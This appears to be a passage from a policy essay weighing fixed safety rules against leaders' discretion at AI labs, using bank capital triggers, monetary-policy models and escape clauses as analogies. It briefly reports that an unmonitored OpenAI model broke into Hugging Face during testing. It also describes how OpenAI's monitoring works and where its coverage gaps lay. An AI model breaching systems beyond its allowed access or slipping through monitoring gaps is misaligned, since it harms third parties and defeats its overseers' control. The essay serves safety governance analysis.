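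Job applicants and customers can reward a safety practice only if they know about it, so a lab may gain a good deal from publishing a risk report and nothing from quietly running a test for two more weeks. Competition is therefore least likely to encourage caution in the internal decisions that outsiders seldom see.

Leaders have sometimes accepted delays despite commercial pressure. OpenAI paused some training of its latest models after the Hugging Face attack, and Zico Kolter testified that his committee had twice asked the company to delay models. Amodei says that Anthropic has often given up revenue or a substantial part of its lead. He is describing his own company, however, and Mowshowitz, who has followed Anthropic's decisions closely, thinks that it sometimes does the right thing to its own disadvantage and sometimes does not. OpenAI's pause is firmer evidence because the company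 announced it. But the pause followed a public disaster, when continuing as before would also have hurt the company, and OpenAI began rolling out Astra within weeks.

### Why the public record is skewed

When a safety decision withstands commercial pressure, the public may never learn of it. If a lab delays a model without having announced a release date, nobody outside notices, and people rarely tell reporters that a test ran for as long as it should have.

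Selective disclosure can make a lab seem to give way to commercial pressure much more often than it does. A lab might make 100 safety decisions under such pressure and give way in 10. If unhappy employees reveal five of those 10, and outsiders hear about only three of the other 90, the lab will have given way in five of the eight known decisions. The public may then conclude that it fails more than 60% of the time, when the true rate is 10%.

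The record may also be skewed in the company's favour, because employees who fear for their jobs keep quiet about safety decisions that were compromised, while executives like to announce the delays they are proud of. Without knowing which bias is stronger, we can't tell from news reports how often discretion fails. There is also no similar lab that has worked under strict rules for years to use as a comparison. Based on these cases, leaders have probably given in to commercial pressure sometimes, which is enough to justify some protection against it, but the cases can't show how much protection is worth having.

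### Telling erosion from honest revision

A lab that relaxes a safety practice may have yielded to commercial pressure, or it may have found that the practice was useless. Outsiders can form a view by looking at when the lab made the change, who gained from it, and whether the lab had given its reason in advance.

If a lab changes a safety practice that would have delayed something it was about to do, it should have to show that the practice was faulty. A change just before a launch also deserves suspicion. Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, reported a revision of OpenAI's framework on 16 April 2025, the day the company released o3. But timing is a less useful test, because by late 2026 OpenAI was releasing models so often that almost any change would fall close to a launch.

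A change should also raise more suspicion when the people who make it benefit from it. Shorter tests let OpenAI release o3 sooner. The benefit of the 2026 reorganisation is less obvious, and nobody appears to have lost a job, but the change gave the research organisation more authority over people who might want to delay its models. A lab can reduce suspicion by giving up the benefit. For instance, if automation really saves testers several weeks, the lab could spend some of that time on tests it had been skipping.

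A company's reason for changing its safety practices is more credible if the company gave it before having to defend the change. If OpenAI had announced in 2024 that it would shorten testing once automated tests found everything that six months of human testing had found in GPT-4, and had then published the comparison, the shorter tests of 2025 would have looked planned. Instead, it cited automation in reply to a critical report. Its defence of the reorganisation is somewhat better, because Chen had told employees about integrating safety with research before the Financial Times reported on the Preparedness team. But a company could use "integration" to justify almost any reorganisation.

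A reason given in advance for relaxing a safety practice is useful only if it is specific enough to turn out false. Whenever a lab adopts a safety practice, its board can ask executives to write down what evidence would persuade them to relax it. If they later propose relaxing it, the board can check whether they have that evidence.

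## When a fixed rule gives the wrong answer

Commercial pressure is a reason to bind leaders in advance, but a binding rule can produce the wrong result in a case its drafters did not foresee. This has already happened in several ways with the labs' safety frameworks, which can be compared with American bank regulators' much longer record of using automatic triggers.

### When the tests are inconclusive

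A capability threshold is useful only if a lab can tell which side of it a model is on. Anthropic often couldn't tell, and it calls the inconclusive results of its biology tests a "zone of ambiguity".

Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, writes in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that Anthropic activated its third level of safeguards in May 2025 as a precaution. More than nine months later, despite a well-funded randomised trial, it still lacked compelling evidence that the risk was high. Karnofsky now thinks he was wrong to imagine a single line that companies would reach early enough to avoid causing serious danger, yet late enough for their warnings to have a realistic chance of bringing about global action.

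Newer models also limit what a long trial can prove. If a trial takes nine months and the lab finishes a new model every three, the lab will have three newer models by the time it gets the results. If the trial shows that the old model was dangerous, the lab can reasonably assume that the newer ones are too, but a safe result would be little evidence that the model it now wants to release is safe.

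Anthropic's earlier policy required caution when a model's capabilities were in doubt. A model could keep the second level of safeguards only if its capabilities were "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds. This worked at the third level because the company could build the safeguards at a reasonable cost. But staff generally took the fourth level to mean protecting model weights from state-backed attackers, and Karnofsky saw no plausible way to do that within two years without pausing development or slowing it nearly to a halt. An inconclusive test could therefore have stopped the company's work. He also doubted that such a pause would persuade anyone else to act, since outsiders would mostly see it as a false alarm.

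### When a declaration is expensive

A lab's own staff usually decide whether a model has crossed a threshold, and the lab bears the consequences. Karnofsky describes feeling an "enormous amount of pressure" at Anthropic to declare that its models lacked the relevant capabilities. Declaring that a model had crossed an upper threshold would have committed the company to a pause or slowdown that its rivals did not have to match. He doesn't think Anthropic made any unreasonable calls.

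Karnofsky had argued for changing the policy for about a year, so his account supports his own decision. It is still fairly credible, because he is admitting a weakness in his employer's risk assessments. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a post for the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund list this incentive among Anthropic's reasons for dropping its pause commitment in February 2026. They largely accept the company's reasoning.

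A little algebra shows how the incentive works. Suppose that declaring a threshold crossed costs a company C, whether or not the model is dangerous, and that keeping quiet costs it H if the model is. Leaders who consider only the company's interests will make the declaration when the probability of danger, p, satisfies

pH > C

If H is 100 and C is 20, the leaders declare once p exceeds 20%. If a tougher consequence raises C to 70, they wait until p exceeds 70%. The tougher rule therefore delays the warning, even though it looks safer.

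A lab can weaken the incentive by making the first response less disruptive, such as a week of tighter security instead of an open-ended halt. It can also give the judgement to people who would lose nothing from the response. An escape clause helps less. Williams and Freund point out that if Anthropic had kept its pause commitment and used the escape clause to proceed, it would have had a reason to argue that it was adding little to the overall risk, even when it was adding a lot.

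OpenAI's warning about Astra in August 2026 is evidence against the view that labs will always avoid declarations that hurt them. OpenAI published it the day after reaching its conclusion. But the company limited the harm to itself by pausing only part of the work on the model. It had also just suffered a public security failure, so hiding the result would have been unusually risky. Outsiders can't see how often a lab has explained away a doubtful result, and they can't infer it from one honest declaration.

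### When the rule covers the wrong activity

Anthropic recalls that language models were essentially chat interfaces when it wrote its first policy in September 2023. Such models could do little harm before customers had access to them, so it made sense to focus on the moment of release. Models can now browse the web, run code and carry out long tasks on their own, so they can cause damage while the lab is still testing them.

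OpenAI's framework kept the older emphasis on deployment for every model below Critical. Most of the document dated from December 2023, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*.

The company's monitoring had a similar gap. OpenAI had focused on internal use of its frontier models and on its frontier reinforcement learning runs, in which a model learns by trial and reward. It considered these the riskiest because they could combine advanced capabilities with access to tools and sensitive systems. It did not monitor all other training runs and tests in which a model could use tools. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, said the company had not been monitoring the model that broke into Hugging Face because it had underestimated what the model could do, The Next Web reported.

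OpenAI had misjudged the model's capability, so a stricter capability threshold would not have corrected this mistake. A rule based on circumstances might have done better, such as one requiring monitoring whenever a model could run code on a machine with any route to the internet, however weak staff believed the model to be.

OpenAI has since adopted something closer to that. Detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token (a small piece of text, processed one at a time) and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators. If these find a likely breach of a critical security boundary, the system pages the safety, security and research teams, who are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

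On 27 June, on-call staff traced an alert to the agents' suspicious activity and decided that the evaluation could continue, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). Under the new procedure, staff who are unsure can continue an evaluation only with proof that nothing is wrong.

Wider coverage takes more computing power. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring adds roughly 20% to what the monitored work uses. The monitoring also still depends on a judgement about capability, because OpenAI requires it for training and tests with tools only when the model is at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. If the company underestimates another model's capability, the same gap could reappear.

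### When the measure stops tracking the danger

In 1975 Charles Goodhart, an economist at the Bank of England, observed that a statistical regularity tends to break down once policymakers use it for control. This became known as Goodhart's law, often summarised as the idea that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target.

Goodhart was writing about the money supply. Growth in the amount of money had seemed to predict inflation, so several governments set targets for it. In 1980 the British government aimed to hold the growth of sterling M3, a broad measure that included most bank deposits, to between 7% and 11% in the first year of its plan. Growth went far above that range, partly because the government had just abolished a penalty on banks whose deposits grew too quickly. Banks had avoided the penalty by arranging credit in forms that the statistics missed, and much of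 this business now returned to their books.

Inflation nevertheless fell, from over 20% in 1980 to about 5% in 1983. If the government had insisted on its target, it would have had to tighten policy further during a deep recession. It gave up the sterling M3 target later in the decade. The US Federal Reserve had a similar experience with a narrower measure of money and stopped relying on it in 1982.

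Two problems in the British case can also affect a safety framework. Banks changed their behaviour to avoid the penalty, as a lab might tune a model to score below a threshold. Changes in the financial system also altered the relationship between money and inflation without anyone trying to cheat. Similarly, a test that measures a chatbot's danger well may work poorly for several hundred agents working together.

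Safeguards, like tests, can suffer from Goodhart's law. Karnofsky says that people who carry out a requirement they think unreasonable may work hard to satisfy its letter and neglect its purpose. He describes a milder version of this in Anthropic's security work. To meet its third-level standard, the company concentrated on a few measures, especially limits on how much data could leave its network, which make model weights harder to steal. He considers this a reasonable bet but worries that the company neglected many duller improvements that would have protected it against a wider range of attacks.

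The same policy also had one of its clearest successes. Karnofsky believes it made Anthropic's models much more resistant to jailbreaks (attempts to get around a model's restrictions) on chemical and biological weapons than they would otherwise have been. That goal was demanding but achievable, and it was closely tied to the harm the company wanted to prevent. Even so, he is unsure whether it deserved all the effort the company put into it.

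### Automatic triggers in American banking

Before 1991, US bank regulators had wide discretion over troubled banks and preferred to deal with them informally. GAO's *Bank Supervision* (1991), a report by the office that audits federal agencies for Congress, examined 72 cases of banks struggling to meet minimum capital standards. In about half, the regulators neither got the bank to raise its capital nor corrected the cause of the problem. GAO concluded that regulators could and should have taken stronger action in 37 of the cases, and that banks were more likely to improve when regulators did.

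GAO proposed a system of tripwires that would force regulators to act on specific unsafe practices. Later that year Congress created prompt corrective action, a procedure that requires increasingly severe measures as a bank's capital falls. Capital is roughly what would be left for a bank's owners after it had paid its debts, and it absorbs losses before depositors or their insurer have to. GAO's *Bank Regulation* (2011) gives the thresholds as they then stood:

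| Category | Total capital, relative to risk-weighted assets | Tier 1 capital, relative to risk-weighted assets | Tier 1 capital, relative to average total assets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well capitalised | 10% or more | 6% or more | 5% or more |
| Adequately capitalised | 8% or more | 4% or more | 4% or more |
| Undercapitalised | Below 8% | Below 4% | Below 4% |
| Significantly undercapitalised | Below 6% | Below 3% | Below 3% |
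| Critically undercapitalised | Tangible equity of 2% of total assets or less, whatever the other ratios | | |

Tier 1 capital is mainly shareholders' equity, and risk weighting gives safer assets less weight. Failing one ratio is enough to put a bank in a lower category. A fast-growing bank with ratios of 9%, 6% and 3.5% would be undercapitalised because the last ratio is too low.

Under the statute, an undercapitalised bank must produce a plan to restore its capital, generally within 45 days. Regulators must generally close a critically undercapitalised bank within 90 days. They can make an exception only if the bank's main regulator and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, which insures deposits, agree on another course and document why it would serve the statute's purpose better.

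The procedure faced few difficult cases until the financial crisis. Between the start of 2006 and September 2010, 569 banks fell into one of the three lowest categories, and 270 of them failed. All 270 failures cost the insurance fund money, although the rule was mainly meant to prevent such losses. The median loss was 27.7% of the bank's assets, compared with 29.1% for the 25 banks that failed without ever reaching the triggers. After GAO allowed for differences in the banks' financial condition, the procedure appeared to reduce losses by one to three percentage points, too little to distinguish from chance.

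Capital was a late signal because a bank's loans can go bad well before its accounts record the losses. By the time its capital has fallen, the bank may be beyond saving. Nearly half of the failures came after two or fewer quarters of undercapitalisation. Four in ten of the 270 banks were already in one of the two worst categories when the procedure first applied to them, so the milder early steps could not help them. Other figures gave better warning. A rise of one standard deviation in a bank's share of bad loans increased its chance of failing within a year from about 2.8% to 7.8%. Federal Reserve OIG (2011), a review by the Federal Reserve's inspector general, found that regulators had implemented the rule appropriately, but that its reliance on capital and the suddenness of the downturn had limited its effect.

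Regulators already had the discretion and the information to act before a bank reached the triggers. GAO found that 82.5% of 252 failed banks had been on a regulator's watch list within the two years before they failed. The median time from listing to failure was 631 days. Yet of 60 banks that failed between January 2008 and June 2009, half had faced no enforcement action outside the procedure until their last 180 days. This record does not support the conclusion that regulators should have relied on their judgement instead of the triggers.

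The procedure also had benefits that losses at failed banks do not measure. Regulators said many banks held extra capital to stay clear of the triggers, and some of those banks may have survived because of it. The procedure also made it easier for state regulators to close a bank when others were pressing them to be lenient. The 90-day deadline gave potential buyers time to examine a failing bank, and officials said this led to higher bids. Of the 29 experts GAO surveyed, 23 wanted to modify the procedure and only one wanted to abolish it without a replacement.

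In 2011, GAO recommended that bank regulators consider automatic triggers based on something other than capital. The regulators considered them but added none, according to ABA Banking Journal. Silicon Valley Bank and Signature Bank had strong capital measures in 2022 but failed in March 2023, at an estimated cost to the insurance fund of $22.5 billion. GAO's *Bank Supervision* (2024) found that supervisors had identified problems at both banks as early as 2018 without issuing an enforcement action. The capital triggers missed the problems, and the supervisors who saw them did not act in time. GAO has since asked Congress to consider requiring non-capital triggers. It also asked the Federal Reserve to set measurable criteria for when a supervisor's concern must lead to stronger action, which would limit supervisors' discretion to delay.

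### How often a case comes up

In *Rules Versus Standards* (1992), the legal scholar Louis Kaplow offers a way to decide when a detailed rule is worth writing. A rule, such as a speed limit of 55 miles per hour, settles in advance what the law requires. A standard leaves some of that to be decided after the event, as when the law forbids driving at an excessive speed and a court decides what was excessive.

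Rules take more work to write, because the writers have to work out the right answer in advance. Standards take more work to apply, because someone has to work out the answer in each case, and the people who must obey them have to guess the outcome. Suppose a rule takes 100 hours to write and 1 hour to apply each time, while a standard takes 10 hours to write and 10 hours to apply each time. The rule takes less total time only if the case arises more than ten times.

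Novelty matters for the same reason. If every case is different, rule-makers may spend most of their effort on situations that never occur. Kaplow also warned against assuming that rules must be crude. A rule can be as detailed as any standard if rule-makers work out the details in advance, so the common complaint that rules ignore circumstances is often a complaint about simple rules.

An AI lab runs tests every day, so a detailed rule suits the question of when a test may connect to the internet. A standard is better for the first model to reach an unfamiliar level of capability, because the lab will know more about the model when it arrives than it does when it writes its policy. But two of Kaplow's conditions may not hold inside a lab. He had in mind a court or agency that applies the standard to other people, whereas a lab's executives apply it to themselves. He also assumed that the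 decision can wait until someone has investigated the facts, and a rapid capability jump may not leave enough time.

### When a crude rule is still the better choice

In December 2025, OpenAI announced that it was planning and evaluating as though each new model could reach High in cybersecurity. Its models had improved from 27% to 76% on a set of hacking exercises between August and November, according to OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance*. Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) reported the announcement on 10 December, about two months before OpenAI released the first model it treated as High. The assumption was crude, since some new models might fall well short of High, but it let the company start preparing before it had a conclusive test result.

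Bank regulators face the same choice between acting unnecessarily and acting too late. GAO says the right balance depends on what each error costs. Suppose a lab expects to build ten models, one of which will be dangerous. Safeguards cost $10 million per model, and the dangerous one will do $200 million of harm without them. A rule that requires safeguards for all ten wastes $90 million on the nine harmless models. If leaders instead judge each model separately, never impose safeguards needlessly, and recognise the dangerous one too late half the time, the expected harm is $100 million. The rule is slightly better, even though nine of the ten models don't need the safeguards it requires.

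At $20 million a model, the rule would waste $180 million and judgement would be much better. Anthropic could afford to apply its third-level safeguards on suspicion, and a lab may be able to do the same with extra monitoring. Halting all development could cost far more, especially if nobody has defined what would end the halt, so a lab that commits to halting on suspicion alone also needs to say in advance what evidence would let it resume.

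## How much to bind: comparing rules, discretion and mixtures

In the inflation model, a central bank that could bind itself to zero inflation always did better than one that chose freely. But nothing unexpected happened in that model, so the bank lost nothing by giving up its discretion. When unexpected events can hit the economy, a rule makes the bank less able to respond to them, and the bank has to weigh that loss against the benefit of removing the temptation to inflate.

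### Adding surprises to the inflation model

Let ε be a shock to output, such as an oil crisis or a sudden boom. Shocks average zero, and their variance σ² measures how large they tend to be. Output above its normal level is now

y = π − πᵉ + ε

People form their expectations before the shock, and the bank chooses inflation after seeing it. The loss is still ½[π² + λ(y − k)²]. Flood and Isard (1988), in *Monetary Policy Strategies*, make the same comparison for an open economy.

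Under a fixed rule of zero inflation, people expect zero and each shock passes straight through to output, so y = ε. The average loss is

½λ(k² + σ²)

Under discretion, the bank takes πᵉ as given and chooses

π = λ(πᵉ + k − ε)/(1 + λ)

Because shocks average zero, people expect inflation of λk, as they did before. Substituting this into the formula gives

π = λk − λε/(1 + λ) and y = ε/(1 + λ)

The bank now raises inflation in a slump and lowers it in a boom, which reduces the effect of the shock on output. The average loss is

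½[λ(1 + λ)k² + λσ²/(1 + λ)]

The rule is better when its loss is the smaller of the two, and the inequality simplifies to

σ² < (1 + λ)k²

The bank should therefore bind itself when temptation is large relative to surprise. With λ = 1 and k = 2, as in the earlier example, the dividing line is a variance of 8. The table gives average losses on each side of that line for shocks that are equally likely to be positive or negative.

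| Size of shock | σ² | Fixed rule | Discretion | Ideal rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +2 or −2 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 3 |
| +4 or −4 | 16 | 10 | 8 | 6 |

In the last column, the bank promises to respond to shocks exactly as it would under discretion but never to push output above normal. This ideal rule always beats both alternatives, but it works only if people can check the size of each shock. Otherwise, the bank could call any ordinary year a slump.

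For a lab, k is the advantage its leaders want, and ε is the difference between the situation they face and the one the framework was written for. A rapid capability jump probably increases both, since there is more to gain and the model is less familiar. If both double, σ² and k² both quadruple and the comparison is unchanged. Whether a jump favors tighter or looser rules therefore depends on whether temptation or surprise has grown more, not on the speed of progress itself.

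Discretion also becomes more attractive when a rule controls its target imprecisely. In Flood and Isard's version, the bank controls the supply of money, which affects inflation with some random error. A bank bound to a fixed rate of money growth cannot correct for that error, as a bank with discretion can. A lab would have the same difficulty with a rule limiting the computing power used in training if computing power were only loosely related to danger.

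Flood and Isard, like Kaplow, think detailed rules suit events that recur. When a rare shock arrives, waiting for the central bank to study it properly may do great harm. After the stock market crash of October 1987, for example, economists broadly agreed on the immediate response, but nobody could say with much confidence how much of the emergency money to leave in the system once prices had stabilised. Flood and Isard therefore favour combining some discretion with a simple rule that outsiders can verify. A lab could similarly commit in advance to isolating a model that breaks out of a test environment, but leave open how long to isolate it.

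### Breaking a rule at a price

One way to combine rules and discretion is to let leaders break a rule but penalize them for it. *Optimal Commitment in Monetary Policy* (Lohmann, 1992) starts from the economist Kenneth Rogoff's proposal to appoint a central banker who dislikes inflation more than society does. Such a banker keeps average inflation low but responds too little to shocks. In Lohmann's version, the government can dismiss the banker but incurs a fixed penalty if it does. The banker can ignore the government's wishes after an ordinary shock, when dismissal isn't worth the penalty. After an extreme shock, the government would accept the penalty, so the banker gives way.

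A numerical example shows the effect of a fixed penalty. Suppose that λ is still 1 and k is still 2, and that 90% of periods bring no shock, 5% bring a slump of −6 and 5% bring a boom of +6. The average loss is 3.8 under the fixed rule and 4.9 under discretion. Now suppose the bank's governor can depart from zero inflation whenever he likes, but at a personal penalty of 2.

If people expect him to keep the rule in ordinary periods, he does, because breaking it would reduce society's loss by only 1.1, less than the penalty. The reduction would be 3.8 in a boom and 16.4 in a slump, so he breaks the rule in both. The average loss is 3.0, close to the 2.9 under the ideal rule.

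The same penalty can also produce a much worse result. Suppose people expect inflation of about 2.1. Keeping inflation at zero would then cause a recession, and breaking the rule in an ordinary period would reduce society's loss by 4.2. The governor breaks the rule and accepts the penalty, which confirms what people expected. The average loss rises to 5.1, worse than under either the fixed rule or full discretion.

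*Destabilizing Effects of Exchange-Rate Escape Clauses* (Obstfeld, 1991) found this problem in a model of European countries that had fixed their exchange rates but could still change them if they accepted some political damage. A country might use this escape clause only in emergencies, or it might end up far worse off than if it had fixed its rate permanently. It could have high unemployment for years without ever using the clause, because workers who expected a devaluation demanded higher wages.

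In the numerical example, a penalty of 5 removes the bad outcome. The governor then keeps the rule in ordinary periods whatever people expect, and breaks it only in a slump. The average loss is 3.4, slightly worse than the best result with a penalty of 2 but better than the fixed rule.

An escape clause in a safety framework can fail for the same reason. If a rival expects a lab to suspend its pause, the rival won't slow down, which makes the pause more harmful to the lab and suspension more attractive. A lab should therefore make the penalty for suspension large enough that its leaders would keep an ordinary pause even if everyone expected them to abandon it.

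The penalty for suspending a rule should also fall on the people who decide to suspend it. Obstfeld points out that a loss to society as a whole cannot by itself lead a policymaker to follow the best escape rule, but a penalty such as a salary cut paid into the government's budget could. At a lab, executives might forfeit part of their pay when they suspend a safeguard. Fining the company instead would work poorly if it led the company to cut its security budget.

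In later work, Lohmann criticises economists who treat the political penalty for overriding an institution as either infinite or zero. Some departures damage an institution's credibility, while others matter too little to anyone to draw complaints. A lab whose framework sets a penalty for suspending a rule can't assume that leaders will face it if nobody outside notices the suspension.

### Limits with freedom inside them

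Another mixture gives leaders complete freedom up to a limit they can never cross. In *The Optimal Degree of Discretion in Monetary Policy*, Athey, Atkeson and Kehoe (2005) ask how much discretion society should give a central bank that has information about the economy nobody else can verify. The bank shares society's goals, but it is tempted to claim every year that conditions justify a stimulus. Tight limits remove that temptation but also keep the bank from acting on what it knows.

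Athey and colleagues prove that, under a fairly common condition on how the bank's information is distributed, the best arrangement is simply a cap on inflation. The bank may choose any rate below the cap. The arrangement doesn't need to keep a record of the bank's past claims or reduce its freedom if it has pleaded special circumstances too often.

The cap should be tighter when temptation is greater. Suppose the bank's information is equally likely to take any value from −4 to 4, where a higher value favours more inflation. In Athey and colleagues' main example, a bank with no temptation needs no cap. If temptation is 1.5, the best cap restricts the bank half the time. If temptation is 4 or more, the bank should have no discretion and should keep inflation at zero.

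This argument for discretion applies only to information that outsiders can't check. If outsiders can observe something relevant, the cap should change with it automatically. A lab's required safeguards could similarly become stricter as test scores confirmed by an outside evaluator rise. Its leaders would then judge only the evidence that nobody else can assess.

*Commitment vs. Flexibility* (Amador, Werning and Angeletos, 2006) studies a person who is tempted to spend too much now but will also learn something about how much she needs. If she removed all her future choices, she could not respond to an emergency. The paper finds that she should commit to saving a minimum amount. The same mathematics applies to a government that values public spending more than its citizens do, and the solution is a spending cap.

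Suppose real needs range from 0 to 10, all equally likely, and temptation makes each need feel a quarter larger. A person with a real need of 9 then wants to spend as though it were 11.25. No real need is that large, so a rule against spending that much discards no useful information about needs.

The best minimum is stricter than this, because some people who have a plausible case are also worth restricting. In this example, it restricts everyone whose real need is above about 6.7 and lets them spend what a need of 8.3 would justify, which is the average real need in that group. A board could set a minimum level of safeguards the same way, by asking what level would be right on average in the cases where leaders will want to go as low as the rule allows.

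Amador and colleagues show that a simple minimum is the best arrangement if the likelihood of different needs doesn't fall too steeply from one level to the next. If it does, removing some of the options above the minimum can help. In *Comment on "Commitment vs. Flexibility"*, Ambrus and Egorov later corrected two of Amador and colleagues' results and showed that the best arrangement may require people with the most urgent need to give something up, so that claiming an emergency involves a sacrifice. This brings the arrangement closer to Lohmann's rule, which allows exceptions but attaches a penalty to them.

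In the models of Athey and of Amador, the shock in each period is also unrelated to the one before. This assumption fits an AI lab poorly, because an AI system that is dangerous in May will still be dangerous in June. Halac and Yared extended Amador's approach to governments whose shocks persist.

### A minimum standard for a lab

For a lab, this kind of limit is a minimum standard that leaders may exceed but not fall below. An example with invented numbers shows when such a standard is better than a rigid rule or full discretion.

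A lab's tests suggest that a new model may be dangerous. There is a 60% chance of a false alarm. There is a 30% chance that the danger is real and no rival is close behind. In the remaining 10% of cases the danger is real and a reckless rival is about to release a similar model without safeguards, so a lab that halts loses the chance to use its own model to help potential victims defend themselves. The lab can halt, continue with safeguards, or continue without them. The losses are:

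| Situation | Probability | Halt | Continue with safeguards | Continue without safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False alarm | 60% | 20 | 4 | 0 |
| Real danger | 30% | 20 | 40 | 200 |
| Reckless rival | 10% | 100 | 30 | 120 |

Suppose the leaders lean towards continuing. When the danger is real and no rival is close, they halt half the time. Otherwise, they continue with the fewest safeguards allowed. A rigid rule makes them halt whenever the tests suggest danger, while a minimum standard requires safeguards but lets them halt if they wish.

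| Arrangement | Loss in a false alarm | Loss in real danger | Loss with a reckless rival | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rigid rule | 20 | 20 | 100 | 28.0 |
| Full discretion | 0 | 110 | 120 | 45.0 |
| Minimum standard | 4 | 30 | 30 | 14.4 |

The minimum standard does best because it rules out the most damaging choice without forcing the lab to halt for every false alarm. Even if the leaders never halted, its expected loss would be 17.4, still lower than the rigid rule's.

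But the safeguards have to work. The rigid rule would be better if continuing with safeguards when the danger is real led to a loss of more than about 131, instead of 40. A lab that has not yet specified the safeguards for its highest threshold, like OpenAI in August 2026, may be in that position, because halting may be the only protection available.

The result also assumes that leaders sometimes continue when they should halt but never halt when they should continue. Suppose that they also panic, perhaps because a recent scandal has made them afraid of criticism, and halt half the time during false alarms and when a reckless rival is close. The expected loss under the minimum standard then rises from 14.4 to 22.7, compared with 17.4 under a rule that requires safeguards and forbids a halt.

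A limit on one side is therefore suitable only when the bias is on that side. Athey and colleagues' model needs no lower limit on inflation because the central bank is never tempted to set inflation too low. Amador and colleagues' model needs no maximum on saving because the consumer never saves too much. The known cases of commercial pressure suggest that AI executives more often lean towards continuing, but the public record is too selective to show that they never make the opposite mistake.

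### When stopping adds to the danger

A more serious objection is that a halt may increase the danger if a careful lab stops and a careless one takes its place. The lab that stopped would also lose influence over industry practice and might lose access to the advanced models its safety researchers need to study. In that case, a rule requiring a halt would not guarantee a minimum level of safety.

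The example allows for this possibility only when a reckless rival is close. Its leaders can tell when one is, but real leaders may not be able to. Suppose they know that their model is dangerous but can't tell whether a rival is about to release something similar. With the probabilities above, the chance of that is one in four. Halting then has an expected loss of 40, compared with 37.5 for continuing with safeguards. Halting becomes the better choice if the chance of a reckless rival falls below 22%.

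So a small change in a guess about another company's plans can reverse the decision. The lab's leaders, who gain by continuing, will usually make that guess. They can nearly always name a rival that seems less careful than they are. The rival's leaders may be saying the same about them, and then both labs continue even if each would have stopped if it trusted the other to stop.

The argument that stopping adds to the danger is therefore sound in some cases, but the people who benefit from it should not be left to decide when it applies. A lab can sort precautions by how much they help a reckless rival. Monitoring AI agents, isolating risky tests and protecting model weights usually give rivals little advantage, so a lab can include them in a minimum standard that applies whatever its competitors do. A long halt may give rivals a large advantage, so the lab should state in its framework what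 evidence about rivals would justify ending it.

A strict security requirement could affect competition as much as a pause. Karnofsky thought that protecting model weights from state-backed attackers within two years would nearly halt Anthropic's work. Precautions should therefore be compared by how much they delay the lab, and a minimum standard is easiest to defend when it contains precautions the lab can sustain.

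### Evidence from American interest rates

Economists have tried to find out whether rules work better than discretion in practice, mostly by studying the US Federal Reserve. Their usual benchmark is the Taylor rule, a formula for interest rates that the economist John Taylor proposed in 1993. In its original form it sets the central bank's interest rate, i, at

i = 1 + 1.5π + 0.5y

where π is inflation and y is the percentage by which output exceeds its sustainable level. If inflation is 2% and output is normal, the rate should be 4%. If inflation rises to 4%, the rate should rise to 7%. Because the rate rises by more than inflation does, borrowing becomes more expensive in real terms and demand slows.

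*Deviations from rules-based policy and their effects* (Nikolsko-Rzhevskyy, Papell and Prodan, 2014) measured how far the Fed's interest rate was from the rates that three versions of the rule prescribed from 1965 to 2013, using the figures officials had at the time. Statistical tests then divided the period into eras of small and large deviations, so the researchers could not choose the dates with the economic results in mind.

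*Historical Performance of Rule-Like Monetary Policy* (Teryoshin, 2023) notes that very few economists have directly tested whether the economy performs better when monetary policy is close to a rule. It describes research that scored economic performance in six ways and found that the economy did better when the Fed's policy was close to a rule. By the researchers' main account, the Fed followed a rule until 1974 and again from 1985 to 2000, and acted with discretion from 1974 to 1985 and from 2001 onwards.

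The direction of cause and effect is uncertain. A central bank may find it easy to follow a formula while the economy is calm, and may depart from it because something has gone wrong. Teryoshin found that deviations from the rule helped to predict later performance, and that performance helped to predict later deviations. He sees some evidence that rules improve performance, since the breaks between eras often coincide with known changes in policy. But the discretionary era after 2001 includes the global financial crisis, and low interest rates were at most one of its causes.

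Where the eras begin and end depends on the method. *The Taylor Principles* (2014), by the same three economists, divides the period by whether rates were above or below the original rule. It treats 1965 to 1979 as a single era in which rates were too low, so the years before 1974, which had counted as an example of rule-like policy, become part of the period of high inflation known as the Great Inflation. Both methods count most of the years from 1987 to 2000 as close to the rule.

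Ben Bernanke, who chaired the Fed from 2006 to 2014, objected in 2015 to treating the Taylor rule as a mandate. Taylor had argued that rates were too low before the financial crisis. Under the original formula, with a broad measure of prices, policy in the early 2000s does look like a large departure from the rule. According to a talk at the Hoover Institution, Bernanke replied in a Brookings Institution post that policy in those years had followed a rule. The two experts disagreed about whether the same decisions had broken the rule because they used different versions of it.

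The formula has other weaknesses as a mandate. It assumes a fixed interest rate for normal times, although the true rate can't be observed and almost certainly changes. Its coefficients match what the Fed did between 1987 and 1992, which doesn't prove they would produce the best results in another period. It also responds to current inflation and output, while central banks usually act on forecasts because their decisions take time to affect the economy.

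A safety framework would have similar problems if it used a fixed formula to set safeguards from test scores. Staff could choose among several reasonable tests, as economists choose among measures of inflation. If the framework did not name the exact test in advance, a lab could make almost any decision and claim to have followed its rule.

The monetary evidence has another limitation as a guide to how far to bind a lab. No law required the Fed to follow the Taylor rule, even in the eras when its choices came close to it, so the studies compare more and less predictable uses of discretion. They are better evidence that leaders should act consistently than that leaders should lose the power to depart from a rule.

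The economist and former Fed governor Frederic Mishkin favours a mixture of rules and discretion. In *Improving the use of discretion in monetary policy*, he argues that central banks should have a fixed goal, such as an inflation target, and should explain how they will respond as new data arrive. Similarly, before running tests, a lab could publish how it expects to respond to each range of results. Its leaders could still choose differently, but outsiders would know the original plan and could ask what had changed.

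## What constitutional emergency powers show about suspending rules

In Lohmann's model, leaders incur a penalty for breaking a rule, but nobody has to decide whether an emergency exists or when it has ended, as someone must under a constitution. Most constitutions contain emergency powers, which let a government set aside some ordinary rules to deal with a war, a revolt or a disaster. *Contracting for Catastrophe* reports that about 70% of countries had such provisions in their constitutions at the end of the Second World War, and about 90% have had them since 2000. *This time is different?* reports that at least 137 countries declared one or more states of emergency between 1985 and 2014. The record of emergency powers goes back to the Roman Republic, further than that of any other rules written to be suspended.

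### The Roman dictatorship

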